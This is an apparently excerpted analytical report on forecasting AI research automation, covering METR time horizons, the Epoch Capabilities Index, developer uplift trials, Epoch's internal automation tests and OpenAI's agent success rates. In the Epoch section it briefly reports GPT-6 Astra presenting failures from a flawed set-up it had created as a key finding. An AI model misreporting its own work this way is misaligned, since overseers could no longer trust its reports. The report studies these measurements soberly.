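To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. By early 2026 it had too few tasks that models couldn't do. Its suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimated lengths for the rest. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved many of the hardest tasks, almost any curve of success rate against task length fitted its results if it stayed high up to about ten hours, whatever it did afterwards.

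The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its upper end was more than twice the length of the longest task. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, so if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the model's place on the trend is uncertain by about 13 months. Understanding AI reported that David Rein of METR wrote, "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it", and concluded that the apparent acceleration of those months could be a statistical artefact.

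With so little data on the longest tasks, small choices in the analysis had large effects. In a note for METR in March 2026, Alexander Barry tested several such choices on Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving these out lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four long machine-learning tasks accounted for most of the difference. Opus 4.6 solved them at least 86% of the time, while the previous model, Opus 4.5, had solved them between 0% and 50% of the time.

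Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. When Barry changed the data so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The logistic curve has only one slope parameter, so failures on easy tasks make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve stayed high for longer and then dropped steeply, which nearly doubled the 80% horizon while shortening the 50% one.

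Replacing METR's curve with reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, and correcting a mistake in the fitting procedure lowered them by up to 20%. Most of these changes fall within the confidence intervals only because the intervals are so wide. Barry thinks the small number of tasks creates more uncertainty than any choice of curve.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The benchmark had been built to avoid saturation, but it had become too easy about 14 months after its release. The November update extended the range METR could measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as some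 open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

### From 16 hours to a month

Forecasters often ask when AI will complete tasks that take a person a month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 working hours. The highest horizon that METR considered reliable on the old suite was 16 hours. To reach 167 hours from there, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 10.4, or log₂(10.4) ≈ 3.4 doublings. That would take about 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about 24 months if it doubles every seven.

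If a model had a 16-hour horizon in April 2026, when Mythos Preview came out, the month-long horizon would arrive in April 2027 at the fast rate and April 2028 at the slow one. Both dates are earlier than the range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 that Kwa and colleagues got by extending their trend. They also used the slow rate, so the April 2028 date is earlier because it starts from a later and higher point. If the horizon rose from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 to 16 hours a year later, it would have doubled 3.1 times, compared with fewer than two times at the slow rate of one doubling every seven months.

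These dates are for a 50% success rate. If 80% horizons remain four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a model needs another 2 to 2.6 doublings to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. This adds seven to nine months at the fast rate and 14 to 18 months at the slow one.

If the true horizon was 8 hours instead of 16, the forecast moves later by one doubling time, which is 3.6 or seven months. The choice of doubling time has a larger effect, which grows with the number of doublings needed to reach the target. The two forecasts here differ by about a year because the target is 3.4 doublings away, and they would differ by about two years if it were seven.

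### Errors in the human times

METR treats the length of each task as known exactly, but people work at very different speeds. Barry estimated that 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. METR probably overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks in the suite, because the highest values in a set of noisy measurements tend to be too high. Barry's rough correction for this lowers the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though he could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

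*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. If METR's times were all too long or all too short by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

Multiplying every task length by 2.3 adds the same amount to the logarithm of every horizon, so the line on METR's chart moves up without getting steeper. The growth rate is therefore robust to this change, but the horizon itself is not. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts a forecast by a little over four months at the fast rate.

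METR also averages only the times of people who succeeded, and in the two suites of longer tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. People who gave up would presumably have needed longer, so the recorded lengths are probably too short. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28–47%, a change about as large as Barry's correction but in the opposite direction.

An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious, because it would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. Suppose the people timed on the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those timed on the one-minute tasks. Then progress from one minute to 16 hours would be 10.9 doublings instead of 9.9, and the doubling time would be about 9% shorter. Even this fairly large bias has a modest effect, because the suite covers such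 a wide range of lengths. It would matter more over the much narrower range from 2024 onwards.

### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

A forecaster who extends METR's line assumes that each doubling of task length is about as hard as the last. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. In METR's formula, a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the record of which models solved it, then fitted the relationship between difficulty and human time without assuming a straight line.

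Difficulty for AI barely rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, the relationship is close to a straight line. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both tenfold increases look the same on METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian held back groups of related tasks and predicted the results on them, their curves outperformed METR's type of curve on all twelve measures they tried.

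The correction matters mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also found that, on a common scale, METR's published horizons match their estimates of each model's underlying ability almost perfectly, and more closely than their corrected horizons do. So METR's chart seems to be a good record of how fast ability has risen, even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

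For forecasts, this is more reassuring about the past than about the future, because the straight line may not continue for tasks that last weeks. If difficulty barely rises between a week and a month, AI could cross that range in a few months, as the flat stretch would have allowed earlier models to do. If difficulty rises steeply there, perhaps because long projects depend on decisions that no short task requires, the same growth in ability would take much longer to produce a month-long horizon. A trend fitted to shorter tasks cannot distinguish between these cases.

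### What kind of work the hours represent

METR times people who are new to a task, such as a contractor given written instructions. On a small set of METR's own code changes, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI performance was consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. At the same ratio, a maintainer would need 9 to 33 hours to do a contractor's month of work. The ratio is probably smaller for month-long tasks, since a newcomer has time to learn the project, but nobody has measured it.

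The tasks are also tidier than most work because they come with complete instructions and a program that checks the answer. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 features of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the work, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. Performance improved about as quickly on the messier half as on the tidier half. This is some evidence that the doubling time applies beyond tidy tasks, although even the messiest tasks in this comparison were scored automatically.

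A different collection of tasks can still give a very different rate. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bugs from open-source projects, the same method gave a doubling time of about 70 days for recent models, against 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the people who estimated how long the bugs take to fix underestimated the easier ones. This would widen the range of task lengths, so the same improvement in a model would cover more doublings. ErnestScribbler could not rule out this kind of error, which varies with task length, in METR's own data.

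Outside software, the time a task takes humans may not be a useful measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by METR in which human time poorly predicted whether AI could answer questions about videos, and another study that found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. If a ten-minute task is about as hard for an AI as a ten-hour one, a time horizon has little meaning.

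Companies could also train their models towards the suite. Solutions to the public tasks are online, with a request not to train on them. Most models score about the same when those tasks are excluded, which suggests that few have memorised the answers. Opus 4.6 was the exception, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the solutions. Barry also points out that the model is unusually good at optimisation problems.

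Training on similar tasks is harder to rule out, and it doesn't require cheating. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as it could for nearly every task in the suite before November 2026. A model trained this way gets better at such tasks, but its horizon may rise faster than its ability to do the rest of a researcher's job. If so, a forecaster who equates the two would expect automated AI research too soon.

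### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does not require data on how long tasks take humans. Its method, by Ho and colleagues, uses a logistic curve to relate a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty to the model's expected score. The method works because some models have scores on more than one benchmark.

Suppose that model A scores 73% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, and that both curves have a slope of 1. A is then one unit above the difficulty of the old benchmark and one unit below that of the new one, so the new benchmark is two units harder. Model B has taken only the new benchmark and scores 73%. It is therefore one unit above the new benchmark's difficulty and three units above the old one's, and should score about 95% on the old one. Because model A took both benchmarks, we can compare model B with models that never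 took the new one.

Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores. A computer adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The fit determines only differences between abilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. On this scale, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The published index uses different units, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

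The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. This yearly gain is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or 13 to 16 points on the published index, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is assigned the score of 130. The fit does not use release dates, so the steady rise is not an assumption of the method.

Ho and colleagues then looked for a change in the pace of progress. The best fit with a single break has ability rising by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, almost twice as fast. METR's data also point to faster growth from 2024. But when Ho and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated data without any acceleration, it still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. The break is more believable because two methods found it, though less so than if each method had used different AI models.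 Companies now look for such breaks in internal versions of the index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) mentions one of these, Anthropic's AECI.

*Messier* (2026), a collection of test results for AI agents, includes a similar statistical fit that ranks models in much the same order as Epoch's. Across 74 models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order. Such agreement is fairly easy to get, since almost any sensible measure puts recent models above old ones. It is also little evidence that the distances between models are right, and forecasts depend on those distances.

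### Turning an index score into hours

An ability of 2.65 means nothing by itself, so Ho and colleagues matched their scores to METR's horizons. The best fit was

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58).

The formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. It gives 108 minutes for o3, compared with METR's measurement of 110, but only 37 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's estimate of about an hour. Because ability is in the exponent, the horizon grows exponentially when ability grows steadily. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months.

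By the same formula, a 167-hour horizon corresponds to an ability of 3.74. That is 1.09 units above GPT-5, or two years of progress from August 2025, which gives a date of August 2027. The confidence interval for the growth rate gives a range from spring 2027 to early 2028. This is almost the same range as the extrapolation from METR's doubling times, but the agreement should not add much confidence, because Ho and colleagues calibrated the formula on METR's horizons and any error in METR's times carries over. None of those horizons was longer than a few hours, so the formula also extrapolates far beyond the tasks that anyone had measured.

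One comparison suggests that the conversion overstates what AI can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons inferred from ECI scores with task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported from their internal work. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the fast rate. Some gap is expected because real work is messier than the tasks behind the formula, but Naam also found that the gap was growing. If so, horizons double more slowly in real work than on METR's tasks, and a fixed correction to the horizon would not fix the forecast.

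The index also has weaknesses. It includes benchmarks regardless of how relevant they are to AI research, and Ho and colleagues think their selection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted and worse on one about locating photographs, where several Gemini models did better than predicted. The combined score does not show whether the index rose because models got better at coding or at geometry, which matters for forecasting automated AI research.

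### What a common scale repairs

Five famous game wins are too few to estimate the average gap between wins more precisely than 3 to 23 years. The doubling time in METR's first task-length trend has a much narrower confidence interval, 166 to 240 days, because every major model adds a measurement whether or not it beats anyone. Including every major model also removes much of the hindsight selection in lists of victories, since a series of disappointing models would flatten METR's trend line. Extrapolating a constant doubling time does not force all future milestones into a couple of years, as extrapolating shrinking gaps does.

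Researchers can also test whether steps in task length are equal. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether one tenfold increase equals another, and found a range where it does not. Nobody could test whether the step from chess to Go equalled the step from Go to poker.

Measures of task length and combined benchmark scores still depend on selection, but of tasks and benchmarks rather than milestones. METR's choice of tasks changed the measured recent doubling time by a fifth, and every task in the suite had to be one that people could do and a program could mark. Neither scale covers much of the judgement involved in choosing research directions or identifies the point at which AI could do research without people.

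Both scales also keep needing new tasks that the best models fail, and for METR these are becoming very time-consuming to measure. METR typically had about four people attempt each task. Four attempts at one month-long task would take 668 hours, so four such tasks would need more human time than the entire original study. As the horizon grows, METR has to rely more on estimated lengths, which are less accurate than measured ones.

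The scales may not show a change that appears in other measurements. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text shows a break from the earlier trend, but the ECI and METR's own combined index do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text before they answer. If so, a model could become much better at prediction without a matching rise in its benchmark scores.

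## Controlled tests of AI on research work

Controlled tests cover some of the research judgement that METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index leave out. In some tests, AI and people do the same tasks. Others compare people working with and without AI.

### Uneven abilities and their likely cause

AI systems are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find no harder. Bengio and colleagues call such abilities "jagged". Their examples of weak spots include reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work.

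The differences in AI performance are fairly small between subjects where a program can check the answers. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits the Epoch index by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Astra's six-point difference equals about five months of progress at the pace of the whole index.

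The larger gap is between tasks where a program can quickly check success and tasks that require judgement. The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt a model makes. One computer can score 1,440 attempts a day if each check takes a minute, but only twelve a year if each check is a month-long experiment. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a new research direction.

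Quick checks also help after training, while the model is working, as Ryan Greenblatt notes in the Redwood Research post on large software tasks. An AI agent can write tests for its own program, run them, fix what fails and repeat this until its budget runs out. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 30% of the time and its attempts are independent. If a program can recognise a correct attempt, ten tries give a 97% chance of success, since 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. Without such a check, the agent has to pick one of the ten blindly, and its chance is still 30%.

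### How one weak part delays a whole job

Milestones record the peaks of an uneven profile, but automating a job requires every necessary part of it. Take an invented job with five parts, at which an AI succeeds 95%, 95%, 90%, 90% and 30% of the time. Its average is 80%, which sounds close to human performance. But if the job fails whenever any part fails, and failures are independent, the AI completes the whole job only

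0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.30 ≈ 22%

of the time. Perfecting the four strong parts would raise this to 30%. Raising the weak part to 90% and leaving the others alone would raise it to 66%.

If a part counts as done at 90%, the AI has reached four of the five milestones. On the logistic curve that links ability to benchmark scores, going from 30% to 90% on the weak part takes three units of ability. If the AI gains one unit a year on that part, it will reach the fifth milestone in three years, however quickly it reached the other four. A forecaster who only counted milestones might expect it sooner.

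Suppose a job has five parts that take equal time, and AI can do four of them almost instantly while a person does the fifth. By Amdahl's law, the work then goes up to five times as fast. The factor by which AI assistance speeds up human work is called uplift, and it can be large years before AI can do the whole job alone. Controlled tests therefore have to measure uplift separately from AI's ability to do the job alone.

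### Research engineering with equal time budgets

In November 2024 METR published RE-Bench, an early comparison of AI agents and human experts on the same seven research engineering tasks, such as making code for graphics processors run faster. The experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, and METR compared their scores with those of AI agents given the same total time.

With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents tried solutions very quickly but gained less from extra time. Someone who compared them at two hours would have recorded a superhuman milestone in 2024 that did not hold at 32 hours.

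Agents have since become much better at this sort of work. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, many of them related to research. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR would need harder tasks to establish an upper limit on its abilities. Yet on a separate, more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

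A later test used the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) included a constrained version of it among five tasks for Claude Opus 5.5. Largely because Claude Mythos 5.2 did well on the same task, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable work. METR still thought, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Even a record time is weak evidence of whether the model would have known which experiment to run next.

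### Developers with and without AI

METR has also tested how much AI helps people. From February to June 2025, it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, most an hour or two long, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task, so neither group of tasks should have been systematically harder.

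Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by about 20%. Their mistake about the direction of the effect is a good reason to be wary of self-reported productivity gains.

A second trial began in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported separate results for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and the 47 new recruits.

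| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more | 0.84 times |
| Later trial, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 times |
| Later trial, new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 times |

Neither of the later results rules out zero effect, and METR thinks both are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

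A trial can miss most of the benefit of AI if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 13.8, so the developer works 1.45 times as fast. If the developer submits only the seven, the measured speed with AI is 1.11 times the speed without it.

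Time measurements have also become less reliable, because developers now often start an agent on one task and work on another while they wait, which makes it unclear how many hours to count toward each. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models speed developers up materially. The returning developers' results also suggest a speedup, and the interviews and the direction of the bias make a real gain likely, but this evidence gives little idea of its size.

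In November 2026 METR tried a design that avoids the selection problem, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant had eight hours of active work to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

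Nobody in the pilot could hold back a task. Nobody had to work without AI either, so the pilot measures the benefit of a newer model over an older one. Multiplying its 1.8 by the 1.2 from the developer trial would not give a total uplift, because the two figures come from different people doing different work. The task is also easy to check, since anyone can time a script.

### Tasks that call for judgement

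People have to mark the judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Designing evaluations is a real part of AI research, and METR's staff are well placed to know which designs they would use. But producing a design that METR would use is a demanding standard. Some human researchers outside METR might also fail it, so a fair comparison would need their designs too. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Evidently a model can pass the bar without producing a design that METR wants. The two ratings show improvement, but they can't be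 used to calculate a doubling time.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI built from its own work. The tasks fall into five categories and include graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch grades the results against the list of requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

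In October 2026 the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this score does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the requirements they meet may be the easy ones. For instance, models were better at suggesting research directions than at turning them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, when a careful scientist would have suspected the set-up.

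Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026). None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two models are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index would not have predicted this difference.

The weaknesses were similar to those METR had seen. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a serious handicap for an agent meant to improve its work through review, because an agent that cannot recognise better work has no basis for revising its own. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor on a more clearly defined job, analysing a data centre.

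The finding that no model met the standard on any task is somewhat less striking given that Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. A test that drops each task once AI can do it will always consist of tasks AI cannot do, so this result could stay the same while AI takes over more of the job. The average scores are more informative. Claude's rose from 65% to 82% between the two rounds, while OpenAI's best score did not change.

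### Reliability on easy questions

An agent that works unsupervised also has to be consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The exam includes only questions that at least one model in a panel of mostly older models answered incorrectly at least once.

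Each model answered every question six times. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. By this measure the top five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Some drop is unavoidable. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is right 97.8% of the time. If its errors fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. The actual figure is 92.4%, because many of its errors fall on a few questions that it gets wrong repeatedly. A user who knew which questions those were could avoid them, but they are hard to predict, because models that failed one question in a family usually solved the other three every time.

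People do not meet this standard either. Four human raters answered the original question in each family, without tools, and were right 90.8% of the time. All four were right on 86 of the 136 questions, or 63%. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all four attempts for 97.5% of questions. The comparison is loose, because the human figure comes from four different people and the model figure from repeated attempts by one model, but it gives no reason to think that the best models are less reliable than people on easy questions in general.

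People and models made errors on different tasks. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always solve. Counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people find very easy, were among the models' weakest tasks. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers.

These visual errors are some evidence against the view that abilities depend mainly on how easily success can be checked, because the number of mugs in a picture is as easy to check as the answer to a sum. Extra reasoning also helps little with visual questions. Reducing the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon lowered the share of families on which it got 16 correct answers by 42 points for mathematical and algorithmic families, but by only 3 for visual ones. A checkable answer may be necessary for fast progress but not sufficient, if the model misperceives the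 picture or its developer has had little reason to train it on such questions. Once a developer does improve a checkable skill, progress can be quick. Claude Fable 5.1 got 16 correct answers on 31% of the visual families, and Fable 5.2 did so on 62%.

Small error rates matter more in a long project. An agent that got each step right 97.8% of the time would finish a 50-step project without a mistake only about a third of the time. The project could still succeed if the agent found and corrected its mistakes.

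### Very large tasks that are easy to check

AI agents have done surprisingly large amounts of work on projects where they can find their own mistakes. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt describes setting agents to work on two pieces of software that would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. He spent an hour or two writing guidance and occasionally reminded the agents of their priorities. They produced what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work. One program came close to or beat a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code.

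Greenblatt estimated that by March 2026, AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was somewhere between a month and several years. This was about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected a ratio of about four. He thought the horizon for 90% reliability was much shorter.

Greenblatt's explanation is that tests turn most mistakes into delays. An agent that makes a bad decision sees a test fail and tries something else. If it can always recover like this, a longer project takes more time but is not much more likely to fail, and each doubling of the time horizon becomes easier than the last. He thinks this has already begun for easily checked software, so METR's 3.6-month doubling time would be too long for that work.

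His agents did much worse on a research problem, even though its results were quick and easy to check. He asked them to improve something people had already optimised well, and they made about as much progress as a strong human professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and at deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

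Greenblatt thinks relatively little of current AI research consists of tasks that are cheap to check and need few ideas. Writing a fast version of a precisely specified experiment is such a task, but tuning a full-scale training run is not, because only an expensive run can show whether a change worked. He therefore expects excellent performance on tasks that are cheap to check to give a moderate speed-up before something else becomes the bottleneck. Still, the results surprised him enough that he raised his probability of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

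### Whether judgement follows at a fixed delay

If judgement trails verifiable skills by a constant interval, forecasters can predict when AI research will be automated by extending the trend for verifiable tasks and adding that interval. They cannot do this if judgement needs training methods that nobody has yet developed, however regular the trend is.

There is some evidence for a delay. Models have passed METR's bar for evaluation design within a year, Claude's scores on Epoch's work have risen, and Epoch now uses AI to make some of its charts. Thomas Kwa's view that early research taste is continuous with the planning needed for coding also supports a delay. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that current methods can produce original ideas, at least where a computer can check them.

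But the delay could grow. Greenblatt suspects that judgement carries over poorly between fields and comes mostly from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, or from reinforcement learning in the field itself. He guesses that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If so, judgement would keep improving with present methods but fall further behind.

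Forecast dates depend heavily on whether the time horizon on judgement tasks grows as fast as the horizon on verifiable ones. Suppose the judgement horizon is now five doublings behind the verifiable horizon, which doubles every 3.6 months. If both grow at the same rate, judgement reaches any given level 18 months later. If the judgement horizon doubles every 7.2 months instead, it needs three years to reach today's verifiable horizon and five years to reach next year's, so the delay grows from three years to four within a year.

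The argument for new methods is that feedback on research is expensive. Companies cannot run millions of month-long experiments to teach a model which ones were worth running. They could train on small, cheap experiments and hope that the skill transfers to large ones, which Greenblatt thinks might not be very hard. They could also have models grade one another's research plans, but models that rate their own output above better human work would make poor graders. If neither approach works, companies will need methods that let models learn good judgement from far fewer examples, as human scientists do.

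Present evidence cannot settle this, because METR's two assessments, made a year apart, are compatible with a fixed delay, a growing delay, or progress that soon stops. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, Newsroom America reports. Each result needs expert graders, and their standards would have to stay the same for years.

Greenblatt thinks that at the current rate of progress, AI is at least several years from matching the research taste of the best human experts. He also thinks a large speed-up in AI research may not require taste that good, because much progress in AI comes from fairly unimaginative work, and AIs that were very fast engineers with mediocre taste could do much of it while people supplied the ideas.

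## Measurements inside AI companies

Unlike outside testers, AI companies can watch agents do the research the companies need. Their records cover real work, which is messier than benchmark tasks, but the companies choose what to measure and publish. In 2026 OpenAI released data on how its research staff use agents, and Anthropic let METR examine internal records of how fast its models were improving.

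### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached this goal. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

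Both goals are looser than the AI Futures Project's milestones. The definition of the intern includes no success rate, so a system that completed only one in ten few-day tasks might qualify. OpenAI relied on its own measurements to decide whether its system did. The company also expects its automated researcher to work under human supervision, so it could reach the 2028 goal and still need its scientists.

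Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Kahn calls this more than three days of research output per human day, but OpenAI measured running time, so eight hours spent on a failed attempt count as much as eight hours spent on a successful one.

The median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices the company charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown. One team had stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with their experiments,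 after attendance fell.

Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. This is consistent with the controlled tests, in which AI was weakest at choosing what to do, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that implements it.

### How often agents finish the work

OpenAI published a second report under the same title in November, with success rates for tasks that researchers had delegated. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of those tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

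| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those involving writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Lack of judgement can't fully explain this gap, because tests can check much of the inference and serving code.

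For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded, rather than timing people on the tasks as METR does. It excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI also found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Agents therefore contribute to many more finished tasks than they finish alone.

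The researchers presumably delegated tasks that seemed suitable for agents, so 46% is not the success rate for all research tasks of that length. Their choices can also change over time. Suppose agents complete 60% of routine tasks and 20% of unusual ones. If researchers delegate nine routine tasks for every unusual one, the overall success rate is 56%. If they become more confident and delegate equal numbers of each, it falls to 40%, although the agents are just as good as before. The real improvement from March to October could therefore be larger than the table suggests, or smaller if researchers learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

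METR's logistic curve can turn these four success rates into a rough time horizon for work at OpenAI. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two bands, the result is:

| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

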